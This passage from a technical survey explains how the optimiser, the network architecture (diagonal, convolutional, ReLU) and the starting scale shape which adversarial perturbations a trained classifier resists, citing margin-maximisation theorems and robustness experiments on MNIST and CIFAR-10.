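To fix this, Scetbon and Dohmatob rescale the inputs to match the attack, which gives each coordinate its own learning rate. In this example, the model then learns the second weight 10,000 times as fast as the first, so training can stop when it has learned almost all of the second and almost none of the first. This restores the factor of 1.6862 for all attacks of this kind. For ℓp attacks, they prove that a suitable rescaling is near-optimal when the coordinates are uncorrelated, but when they are correlated, even the rescaled method can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

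## Same optimiser, different linear network: diagonal and convolutional layers

In the linear models so far, the optimiser adjusted each weight of the classifier directly. A linear classifier can also be the product of several layers. Such a network computes the same functions as a single weight vector, but gradient descent may reach a different classifier because it favours small layer parameters, which do not necessarily give small classifier weights. Changing the layers can therefore change which attack the classifier resists, even with the same optimiser, loss and data.

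### The norm of the parameters and the norm of the classifier

Let θ be the list of the network's parameters and β the weight vector they produce, so that f(x) = β·x. Multiplying every parameter of an L-layer network by c multiplies β by cᴸ, so the network is homogeneous.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved that gradient descent on the exponential loss takes the direction of θ to a KKT point of this problem:

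minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ β·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example.

They assume that the loss goes to zero and that the parameters and gradients converge in direction. The constraints are the same as in the minimum-norm problem for an ordinary linear classifier, but the norm being minimised is that of θ.

Let R(β) be the smallest value of ‖θ‖₂² among all parameters θ that produce β. If training reaches the global minimum of the problem above, the resulting β minimises R(β) under the same constraints. If R(β) is an increasing function of some norm of β, the classifier is maximally robust to perturbations measured in the dual norm.

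In a fully connected network, every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices, with sizes measured in the Frobenius norm. The length of β is at most the product of these sizes, and an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so

‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² ≥ L(‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖)^(2/L) ≥ L‖β‖₂^(2/L).

Both inequalities become equalities when the layers have equal norms and each layer has rank one and is aligned with the next. So R(β) = L‖β‖₂^(2/L), which increases with ‖β‖₂ for every depth L.

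Gradient descent on a fully connected linear network thus favours the same ℓ2 solution as on a single weight vector, so extra layers do not change the threat norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this under the assumptions above. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that with infinitely small steps the parameters also reach the true minimum if the total loss ever falls below 1.

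These results are for networks with one output. For networks with several outputs, Gunasekar and colleagues argue from work on a related problem that two fully connected layers favour a small sum of singular values, whereas a single layer favours a small Frobenius norm. Depth can therefore matter when there are more than two classes.

### Diagonal networks

A diagonal network never mixes the coordinates of its input. A common version has two parameters for each weight:

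w = u₊² − u₋²,

where we square each coordinate separately. The second vector, u₋, allows negative weights. This network can still produce every linear classifier, but its cheapest parameters have a different cost:

1. Take one coordinate with weight wⱼ ≥ 0, and let a and b be its entries in u₊ and u₋. They must satisfy a² − b² = wⱼ.
2. Their contribution to ‖u‖₂² is a² + b² = wⱼ + 2b². This is smallest at b = 0, where it equals wⱼ.
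3. If wⱼ is negative, the same argument with a and b exchanged gives −wⱼ. The smallest contribution is therefore always |wⱼ|.
4. Adding up the coordinates gives R(w) = ‖w‖₁.

Minimising the ℓ2 norm of the parameters is therefore the same as minimising the ℓ1 norm of the classifier. Gradient descent on this diagonal network favours resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, which required coordinate descent in an ordinary linear model. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the same equivalence for adversarial training, which is ordinary training when ε = 0.

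Changing the network changes how fast each weight can move. Suppose every parameter starts at α > 0, and let gⱼ be the slope of the loss in wⱼ, with its sign reversed. With tiny steps, the entries of u₊ and u₋ change at rates 2agⱼ and −2bgⱼ. Their product ab therefore stays at α², and wⱼ changes at the rate

4√(wⱼ² + 4α⁴) · gⱼ.

While the weights are much smaller than α², the square root is about the same for all of them, and w follows ordinary gradient descent. Once they are much larger, each weight moves at a speed proportional to its size. Large weights then grow faster than the rest, and the classifier comes to rely on few coordinates.

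For the single training point (3, 4), the equations have an exact solution, w = 2α²(sinh 3s, sinh 4s), where s grows during training. The function sinh z is close to z for small z and to eᶻ/2 for large z. The classifier therefore starts out along (3, 4), with an ℓ∞ radius of 3.57, and ends up along (0, 1), with the best possible radius of 4. The starting scale α has a large effect on when this happens:

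| Starting scale α | ℓ∞ radius at a loss of 10⁻⁶ | Loss at which the radius reaches 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.59 | about 10⁻¹²³⁴⁷ |
| 0.1 | 3.81 | about 10⁻¹²³ |
| 0.01 | 3.93 | 0.06 |

The effect is larger for the earlier point with one coordinate of 1 and a hundred of 0.1. The ℓ∞ radius there was 0.18 for gradient descent and 1 for coordinate descent. When the diagonal network is trained to a loss of 10⁻⁶, its radius is 0.25 if it starts at α = 1 and 0.91 if it starts at α = 0.1.

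Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied this change for general separable data. They proved that, with two layers and a large α, the classifier stays near the ℓ2 solution as long as log(1/loss) is much smaller than α². It approaches the ℓ1 solution when log(1/loss) is much larger than α², provided that the examples nearest the boundary stay the same. On one dataset with three training points and α = 1, getting close to the ℓ1 solution required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, too small to store as a double-precision number. With α = 100, even moving slightly away from the ℓ2 solution required a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰.

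A diagonal network therefore gains ℓ∞ robustness in practice only if its parameters start small. If they start too small, however, training begins slowly, because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the parameter itself.

A parameter that starts at zero never moves. If both parameters for the second coordinate of (3, 4) start at zero, training ends in the direction (1, 0), with an ℓ∞ radius of 3 instead of 4. This direction is a KKT point of the parameter problem, although a small change to the zero entry of u₊ would allow a smaller norm. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient descent can end at such points in two-layer diagonal networks, so a theorem that guarantees only a KKT point does not guarantee the largest margin. Their construction relies on a special starting point, and starting every parameter at α > 0 avoids the problem in this example.

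The choice of optimiser still matters in a diagonal network. Sign descent on the point (3, 4) changes both entries of u₊ by the same amount, and does the same to the entries of u₋. The classifier then points along (1, 1), as it did without the extra parameters, and resists ℓ1 attacks best.

### Convolution and frequency

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of its input. Image classifiers use such layers because a feature such as an edge can appear anywhere in a picture. The theory considers a simpler case: a one-dimensional signal x of length d, filters that are also of length d, and circular convolution, in which the filter wraps round from the end of the signal to the start. The layer's output at position i is

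(x ⋆ v)ᵢ = (1/√d) Σₖ vₖ xᵢ₊ₖ,

where v is the filter and the index i + k starts again from 0 after d − 1. A linear convolutional network with L layers has L − 1 of these, followed by one weight vector that adds up the result.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of d waves of different frequencies. Its coefficients are

x̂ₖ = (1/√d) Σₚ xₚ exp(−2πi pk/d), for k = 0, …, d − 1,

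where i is now the square root of −1. Each coefficient is a complex number, whose magnitude gives the strength of that frequency and whose angle, or phase, gives the position of the wave. The factor 1/√d makes the transform preserve ℓ2 lengths and inner products.

Convolution mixes positions but not frequencies. At each frequency, the magnitude of β̂ is the product of the magnitudes in the individual layers, so a convolutional network is a diagonal network in the frequency domain. With two layers, let p and q be the magnitudes of the two layers' coefficients at some frequency. They must satisfy pq = |β̂ₖ|, and p² + q² is at least 2pq, with equality when p = q. Adding up all the frequencies gives

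R(β) = 2‖β̂‖₁.

For L layers, the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means gives R(β) = L Σₖ |β̂ₖ|^(2/L). This increases with the ℓₚ norm of the Fourier coefficients, ‖β̂‖ₚ = (Σₖ |β̂ₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 2/L.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network converges to the classifier with the smallest ‖β̂‖₁ that gives every example a score of at least 1. They keep the earlier assumptions and add that the phases converge. This classifier tends to use few frequencies, just as one with a small ‖w‖₁ tends to use few coordinates.

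### What two convolutional layers resist

Faghri and colleagues turned this result into one about robustness. Since the transform preserves inner products, a perturbation δ can change the score by at most

|β·δ| ≤ ‖β̂‖₁ · maxₖ |δ̂ₖ|.

A perturbation that matches the phase of β̂ at every frequency reaches this bound. The dual of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is therefore the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, the largest magnitude among the perturbation's Fourier coefficients. A two-layer linear convolutional network trained with gradient descent is maximally robust to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all limited in magnitude.

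This threat norm differs greatly from a limit on each pixel. For a signal of length 1,024, changing one entry by 1 gives every Fourier coefficient of the perturbation a magnitude of 1/√1024 = 1/32. Shifting every entry by 1/32 gives a coefficient of 1 at frequency zero and 0 at all others. Both changes have an ℓ2 length of 1, but their Fourier-ℓ∞ sizes differ by a factor of 32. A budget of 1/32 allows the first change in full but limits a uniform shift to 1/1024 per entry.

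No Fourier coefficient can exceed ‖δ‖₁/√d, so a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of ρ guarantees an ℓ1 radius of at least ρ√d. (Faghri and colleagues write that perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm exceed the network's limit at some frequency. This inequality implies the opposite.)

A single training point, (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, shows how three networks differ under the same optimiser. Its Fourier coefficients are also 3, 1, 1 and 1. If training reaches the minimum of R in each case, the classifiers are:

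| Network trained with gradient descent | Direction of the classifier | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ | Radius in Fourier-ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | (3, 1, 1, 1) | **3.46** | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal, two layers | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | **3** | 1.5 |
| Convolutional, two layers | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | **3** |

The diagonal network uses only the largest coordinate, and the convolutional network uses only the strongest frequency, which here is the average of the input. The convolutional network has half the ℓ∞ radius of the diagonal one.

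Faghri and colleagues tested the corollary on the synthetic data from their other linear experiments. A penalty on ‖β̂‖₁ gave about the same Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness as a convex solver. The two-layer convolutional network approached that solution slowly, and a small gap remained at the end, which they attribute to limited training time. The results on diagonal networks suggest that the starting scale may also have contributed to the gap.

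The claim is weaker for more than two layers because the exponent 2/L is below 1, which makes the problem non-convex. Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, and there may be many such points.

Even the true minimum may not be maximally robust. We can see this in a three-layer diagonal network, which replaces frequencies with coordinates but has the same exponent, 2/3. Take the training points (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), both with label +1. The weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5) both give every point a score of 1:

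| Weights | Sum of \|wⱼ\|^(2/3) | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | **2** | **0.5** |
| (0, 0, 2.5) | **1.84** | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The second classifier uses fewer coordinates, so the smaller exponent favours it, even though its ℓ∞ radius is a fifth smaller. Both classifiers satisfy the first-order conditions, so theory does not rule out either. For the same reasons, the robustness corollary of Faghri and colleagues covers only two layers.

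Real convolutional networks also use narrow filters, often only a few pixels wide. A narrow filter cannot set the strength of each frequency independently, so the formula for R(β) no longer applies. Gunasekar and colleagues say that their result extends directly to two-dimensional images, and they expect a similar result for inputs padded with zeros instead of wrapped around. For networks with several filters per layer, pooling and non-linear units, they expect a bias that is at least related to this preference for few frequencies, though not exactly the same.

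### The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack

To measure this kind of robustness, Faghri and colleagues designed an attack with a budget ε for every frequency. Against a linear classifier, the frequencies contribute separately to the change in the score, so the attacker can choose the best coefficient for each one. The contribution of frequency k is largest when δ̂ₖ has magnitude ε and lines up with β̂ₖ. The worst perturbation for an example with label y is therefore

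δ̂ₖ = −yε · β̂ₖ/|β̂ₖ|,

which the attacker converts back into an ordinary signal. Dividing a complex number by its magnitude keeps only its phase, much as the sign function keeps only the sign of a real number. The formula is thus the frequency version of the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. Since β is real, its coefficients come in matching pairs that make the perturbation real as well.

Against a deep network, the attack is a form of projected gradient descent, which adversarial training also uses. Each step takes the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the input, gives all the coefficients the same magnitude and converts the result back to pixels. The limit ε applies to each frequency instead of each pixel. It can also vary by frequency, so an attack can be restricted to gradual changes across the image or to fine detail.

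Faghri and colleagues ran the attack on about 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. One model had standard training, and other researchers had trained the rest to resist ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks or natural corruptions such as noise and blur. For each model, Faghri and colleagues recorded the largest ε at which the attack lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

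Models trained only on corruptions did about as well by this measure as models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. At ε = 20/255, every model got nearly every prediction wrong. Faghri and colleagues conclude that the attack is strong against the robust models of the time.

The second result is less surprising given the size of that budget. A perturbation that uses the full ε at every frequency has the same ℓ2 length as one that changes every pixel by ε. At 20/255, this is 2.5 times the length of a full ℓ∞ perturbation at 8/255, a standard budget for CIFAR-10. Many attacks of this size would probably defeat models trained for smaller perturbations. The comparison between types of training is more informative, although a drop of one percentage point shows only where a model starts to fail.

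On a model with standard training, ℓ∞ perturbations resembled random noise, while Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations focused on details of the object. Attacks on high frequencies succeeded with a budget of 8/255, but in one illustration an attack restricted to low frequencies failed until the budget reached 50/255. The corollary does not predict this difference because it treats all frequencies alike.

These 2021 tests do not show whether convolutional layers make deep networks more robust in the frequency domain. All the models were non-linear, most were trained specifically to be robust, and the experiment did not compare them with similar networks without convolutions.

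## Non-linear networks: when a large margin does not mean robustness

A linear network of any depth computes β·x, so an example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by a dual norm of β. This formula no longer holds when there is a non-linear function between the layers. The argument for linear models relies on the optimiser maximising a margin and on that margin being equal to the robust radius. In many non-linear networks, the optimiser still maximises a margin in a weaker sense. But the margin can differ so much from the robust radius that, among several networks that fit the same data, the one with the largest margin is the easiest to attack.

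### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

The most common non-linearity is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer ReLU network with h neurons computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_hσ(w_h·x + b_h).

Neuron j is active on an input x if w_j·x + b_j is positive. Doubling all the parameters θ multiplies the output by four, so the network is homogeneous of order 2. ReLU networks with L layers are homogeneous of order L if they have no biases or skip connections.

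As in linear models, scaling up the parameters leaves every prediction unchanged, so only their direction matters. The natural margin is

γ(θ) = min over i of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ,

which we can call the parameter margin because the weight norm measures all the parameters of the network. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied how gradient descent changes this margin under exponential-type losses. They assume that at some point the loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the ℓ2 parameter margin never decreases, and every limit of the direction θ/‖θ‖₂ points towards a KKT point of

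minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example.

Unlike the earlier theorem for linear networks, this one does not assume that the loss goes to zero or that the direction converges. Gronich and Vardi note that Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction does converge. For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary gradient descent requires the network to be twice differentiable in its parameters, which ReLU networks are not.

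As in diagonal networks, a KKT point need not have the largest margin. The margin also grows slowly. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits with a fixed learning rate, the margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. It reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

### Steepest descent, Adam and Muon

*Flavors of Margin* proves the same result for steepest descent in any norm, assuming infinitely small steps and replacing ℓ2 in the problem above with the optimiser's own norm. This covers gradient, sign and coordinate descent on ReLU networks. An earlier version of the paper did not prove convergence to KKT points for sign and coordinate descent.

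To prove that the margin rises, let J be the summed exponential loss and G the dual norm of its gradient.

1. Steepest descent lowers J at the rate G², while ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most G.
2. In a homogeneous network, stretching θ changes each score z at a rate of L times that score. The inner product of θ with the negative gradient is therefore L times the sum of z·exp(−z) over the examples. No score is below log(1/J), so this is at least L·J·log(1/J).
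3. The same inner product is at most ‖θ‖G. Therefore J·log(1/J) is at most ‖θ‖G/L.
4. The quantity log(1/J) grows at the rate G²/J. Relative to its size, this is at least LG/‖θ‖, which is also the fastest relative growth possible for ‖θ‖ᴸ.

The ratio log(1/J)/‖θ‖ᴸ therefore never falls once J is below 1, and it approaches the parameter margin as the weights grow. As in the linear proof, the argument holds only for the optimiser's own norm, so margins in other norms need not increase.

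Gronich and Vardi extended the KKT result to Muon, Signum and a version of Adam without the stability constant. Signum and Adam lead to KKT points for the ℓ∞ weight norm. When Muon trains every layer, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. People often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. The norm is then the larger of two terms, one for each group, and the ratio of the two learning rates sets their relative weight. Changing that ratio therefore changes which margin training favours.

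These theorems need stronger assumptions than the one for steepest descent. The network must be smooth in its parameters, which excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU, max(0, z)². The learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is 1/√t for two layers, but its sum over all steps must still be infinite. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction converges to a limit with a positive margin, and analyse infinitely small steps.

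Their experiments support the predicted pairing. They trained two-layer networks to separate odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images, with ten random seeds, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest margin in the ℓ2 norm, Signum and Adam in the ℓ∞ weight norm, and Muon in its spectral norm. The order was the same with ordinary ReLU, although those runs did not appear to meet a condition under which the proof would extend to ReLU. In these experiments, they set Adam's stability constant to 10⁻²⁰, far below its default.

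*Flavors of Margin* reports that Adam with the default constant goes through the same two phases as in linear models when it trains two-layer networks on a pair of MNIST digits. After Adam fitted the training set, the margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm first rose, as under sign descent. Only after the loss had dropped below 10⁻⁷ did this margin fall and the ℓ2 margin slowly grow.

### From the parameters to the input

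None of these margins is a distance in input space. They do still give a lower bound on the robust radius. In a two-layer ReLU network, a perturbation δ changes the output of neuron j by at most |w_j·δ|, so the score changes by at most

Σ |v_j|·|w_j·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ · Σ |v_j|·‖w_j‖₂ ≤ ½‖θ‖₂²·‖δ‖₂.

The last step uses the fact that ab is at most ½(a² + b²). If every training example has a score of at least γ‖θ‖₂², no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 2γ can change a prediction. The same reasoning gives a bound for each of the other norms:

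| Method | Weight norm in the parameter margin γ | Guarantee for a two-layer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 radius of at least 2γ |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ radius of at least 4γ |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 radius of at least γ/h |
| Spectral descent | largest spectral norm of a layer | ℓ2 radius of at least γ |

The pairing between optimisers and threat norms therefore holds only as a set of lower bounds on robustness. Lyu and Li cite such a bound as a reason to train for longer, and in their experiments longer training noticeably increased ℓ2 robustness on both training and test images.

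For a linear classifier, the corresponding bound is exact because one perturbation can reach it. In a ReLU network, the sum above includes every neuron, even though many may be inactive near a given input. A network can have a small parameter margin because its total weights are large, and still have a large robust radius because its output changes little under any small perturbation.

An example adapted from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, shows how far apart the two quantities can be. There are 100 training points in 100 dimensions. Point i has a 10 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, the first 50 points have label +1, and the other 50 have label −1. Any two points are 14.1 apart, so no classifier can have an ℓ2 radius above 7.07. Consider three networks that give every point a score of exactly 1:

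- **One neuron per point, with biases.** Neuron j computes σ(0.2xⱼ − 1), and its output weight is the label of point j. The bias keeps it inactive on every other point.
- **One neuron per point, without biases.** Neuron j computes σ(0.1xⱼ).
- **One neuron per class.** The positive neuron computes σ of 0.1 times the sum of the first 50 coordinates. The negative neuron does the same with the other 50.

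Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number does not change the function, so we can use the scaling with the smallest norm:

| Network | ‖θ‖₂² | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Actual ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with biases | 204 | 0.01 | **5** |
| One neuron per point, without biases | 20 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| One neuron per class | 2.83 | **0.71** | 1 |

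The order reverses, and the network with the best guarantee has the smallest actual radius. This network is also the true optimum, with the largest parameter margin of any two-layer ReLU network without biases on this dataset, so its fragility is not due to training stopping at a poor KKT point.

Sharing a neuron among 50 orthogonal points reduces the total weight, because the shared neuron replaces 50 neurons and its weight vector needs to be only √50, or about 7, times as long as that of a neuron for one point. But an attacker can then change the score through all 100 coordinates. Lowering each of the first 50 by 0.1 and raising each of the others by 0.1 brings a positive point to the boundary with a perturbation of ℓ2 length only 1. In the network with biases, such a perturbation affects only one neuron, and the attacker has to lower a single coordinate by 5 to reduce that neuron's output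 to zero.

### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow has this problem on a class of datasets. Each dataset has m points of length √d in d dimensions, with a constant fraction of the points in each label class. The theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. If the points are orthogonal, p is zero and m can be about d/3.

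Under these conditions, every KKT point of the ℓ2 problem is vulnerable to a perturbation of length of order √(d/m) along the sum of yᵢxᵢ. Subtracting this vector from any positive training point, or adding it to any negative one, flips the predicted label. Yet a network with one neuron per point, built like the first one in the example, is robust to every perturbation up to a constant fraction of √d. When m is proportional to d and the inner products are of constant size, the successful attack has constant length, even though the radius of robustness that a network can achieve grows like √d.

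The proof starts from the KKT conditions. At a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs,

w_j = v_j · Σ λᵢ yᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where λᵢ ≥ 0 is zero unless example i has a score of exactly 1, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ and 0 if it is not (at the kink it may be anything in between). Vardi and colleagues first show that every example has a score of exactly 1, so all of them contribute. They then move a positive example against the sum of yᵢxᵢ. The inputs to the positive neurons cannot rise, and the negative neurons gain enough output to lower the score by at least 2, which takes it from 1 to −1 or below.

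This argument does not depend on the network's width or starting weights. The same vector works as an attack on all the training points and against every network that gradient flow could reach on the same data. In practice, too, a single perturbation often works on many images or against several models.

The limit on m is the theorem's main weakness, since real datasets usually have more examples than coordinates. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets of random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions and with as many as d^1.5 examples. A perturbation much shorter than √d in the same direction still flipped the classification of every example on the margin. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest, so the attack worked on nearly the whole training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the networks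 were trained to a loss below 10⁻³⁰, which required a steadily increasing learning rate. The results therefore describe the limit of training more than the point where training usually stops.

### Clustered data and new examples

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem from attacks on the training set to attacks on new inputs, which matter more. It does this by replacing individual points with clusters. Each example comes from one of k Gaussian clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. All the examples in a cluster have the same label, and each label has a constant fraction of the clusters. The training set needs at least about k·(ln d)² examples and can be much larger than d.

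With high probability, every KKT point of the ℓ2 problem then classifies new examples almost perfectly, even if the network has far more parameters than examples. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres flips the predicted label of almost every new example. A network with one neuron per cluster, again with a negative bias, is also accurate and resists perturbations up to √d/8. Gradient flow never converges to a network this robust when k is large. For a small, fixed number of clusters, √(d/k) and √d differ only by a constant factor, so the theorem shows no meaningful gap in robustness.

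These data are also linearly separable, so a classifier can have high clean accuracy without being robust. The linear classifier along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres is accurate but sensitive to changes in all k cluster directions. Frei and colleagues show that the ReLU networks at KKT points share this sensitivity, despite being non-linear. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, does not have this sensitivity. If the clusters are tight, changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d.

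The clusters are well separated by design. If examples with opposite labels were close together, no classifier could be robust, so a lack of robustness could not be attributed to the optimiser.

The theorem's constants require very high dimensions. With exactly orthogonal centres and d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the stated condition allows at most nine clusters if the noise has standard deviation 1/√d in each coordinate, and none if the standard deviation is 1. Experiments on feature averaging show the same behaviour under milder conditions.

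### Why neurons average the clusters

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed the training process instead of its limit. They train a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights on k clusters with exactly orthogonal centres, using ordinary gradient descent with small steps and tiny starting weights. They prove that the incoming weights of every positive neuron soon become nearly proportional to the sum of the positive cluster centres, and those of every negative neuron to the sum of the negative centres. The trained network is the one-neuron-per-class network from the example, repeated across the whole layer.

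The gradient at the start of training helps explain this. While the weights are tiny, every example's score is near zero, and the slope of the loss is nearly the same for all of them. The gradient therefore moves a positive neuron equally far towards each positive example that activates it, and away from the negative ones. A ReLU neuron that has moved towards one positive cluster can move just as easily towards the others, because a two-class loss does not reward it for distinguishing between them.

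The resulting network has almost perfect clean accuracy, but perturbations of order √(d/k) reduce its robust accuracy to nearly zero. Unlike the KKT theorems, this one applies after a finite number of steps, but it requires strong assumptions, including a dimension that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. In their synthetic experiment, Li and colleagues used only 3,072 dimensions for ten clusters, yet the weights averaged the centres after 100 steps.

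They also prove that more detailed labels can solve the problem. If each example is labelled with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent on a k-class network finds separate features. Merging the network's outputs back into two classes gives a classifier whose radius is of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. Li and colleagues construct another network that also predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging one, so the labels alone do not guarantee robustness. In this case, the implicit bias of gradient descent favours the robust solution.

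One experiment compared a deep network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes with another trained on the same classes merged into two groups of five. A similar experiment on MNIST used odd and even digits as the two groups. As the ℓ2 perturbation budget increased, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-group task than those trained with two.

This agrees with the theory but does not isolate the mechanism, because finer labels also give the network more information about each image. The more direct evidence of averaging on CIFAR-10 comes from the last two layers of a network whose earlier layers were pretrained. The "features" there are average activations for each class, not patterns in the pixels.

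### An activation that separates the clusters

If averaging wins because one ReLU neuron can cheaply serve many clusters, a different activation could make sharing expensive. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a polynomial ReLU, which replaces σ(w·x) with

σ(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖₂^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. At p = 1 it is the ordinary ReLU. As p increases, a neuron responds less to inputs that are not closely aligned with its weights. Dividing by ‖w‖₂^(p−1) keeps a two-layer network homogeneous of order 2.

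We can see the effect on the parameter margin by comparing two ways to give 50 orthogonal inputs of length 1 a score of 1 each. A neuron pointing at their average has a cosine of 1/√50 with each of them, so it needs |v|·‖w‖₂ = 50^(p/2). Fifty separate neurons need 1 each. The smallest possible ‖θ‖₂² is twice the total:

| Power p | Total \|v\|·‖w‖₂ for one shared neuron | Total for 50 separate neurons |
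|---|---|---|
| 1 | **7.1** | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 354 | **50** |

Between these two networks, margin maximisation favours sharing when p is below 2 and separation when p is above 2.

Min and Vidal compare the robustness of the two solutions on data with K tight clusters, whose centres are orthogonal and have length 1. The averaging ReLU network fails against ℓ2 perturbations slightly larger than 1/√K. For every p of at least 2, the network with one polynomial neuron per cluster withstands perturbations up to slightly below √2/2 (about 0.71). No classifier can do better on these data, because √2/2 is half the distance between two centres. For the earlier 100 points of length 10, the two thresholds would be 1 and 7.07.

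Separate neurons are not enough without the higher power. In the 100-point example, the network with one ReLU neuron per point and no biases has a radius of only 1.40, because an attacker can slightly activate all 50 neurons of the opposite class at once. Squaring the activations removes the attacker's advantage, because the squares of many small activations add up to very little.

The robustness theorem describes networks that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjectured that gradient flow reaches these networks when the starting weights are small and the power p is at least 3 but not too large, and they supported this with a preliminary analysis and experiments. If p is very large, a neuron that is not aligned with the input gives almost no output, so its gradient nearly vanishes. Li and colleagues later proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU, for fixed output weights.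 Min and Vidal also report that, on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks.

### Very wide networks

A very wide network with suitable starting weights can fit its training data while each weight barely moves. This is the lazy regime. The network then behaves almost like a linear model,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ denotes the starting parameters and the gradient with respect to the parameters acts as a fixed list of features of x. Researchers call the corresponding similarity measure between inputs the neural tangent kernel.

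The model is linear in θ but not in x. A large margin keeps examples far from the boundary in feature space, but an attacker changes the input, and a small change in the input may move the features a long way. Deriving a robust radius from the margin therefore needs a separate argument here too.

We can conclude little from the negative theorems about networks that stay in the lazy regime. Frei and colleagues state that their results concern the opposite case, where the features change during training. Their theorem holds at any width, but only in the limit where the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without bound, so the network must eventually leave the lazy regime. If training stops at an ordinary loss, a very wide network may still be far from any KKT point, like the diagonal networks with large starting weights.

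Researchers have also proved that ReLU networks with random weights are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. This makes fragility plausible in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their random initial values. But Vardi and colleagues caution that properties of random networks may not hold after training.

### Whether another optimiser would help

Both KKT theorems about fragility, for nearly orthogonal points and for clusters, concern gradient flow, and the feature-averaging theorem concerns gradient descent. The proofs do not carry over directly to sign descent, coordinate descent, Adam or Muon, because they rely on each neuron's weights being a combination of training inputs. This property follows from the ℓ2 norm in the KKT conditions, and with another norm the conditions constrain the weights differently. Gronich and Vardi measured parameter margins for several optimisers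 but not robustness, and list the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

The 100-point example suggests that the answer depends on the threat norm:

| Network | ‖θ‖₁ | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with biases | 219 | 5 | **5** | **5** |
| One neuron per point, without biases | 63 | **10** | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| One neuron per class | **8.9** | **10** | 1 | 0.10 |

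Coordinate descent favours a small ‖θ‖₁, and the averaging network has by far the smallest of the three. In a linear model, coordinate descent gives the best protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Here, however, its preferred margin favours the averaging network, whose ℓ∞ radius is 50 times smaller than that of the network with biases.

Sign descent also favours averaging. If the two networks without biases have 100 neurons each, the margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm is 500 when every neuron averages its class and 10 when each neuron fits one point. But sign descent is matched to ℓ1 attacks, and the averaging network has a radius of 10 against them. No classifier can have a larger radius, because 10 is half the ℓ1 distance between two points of opposite classes.

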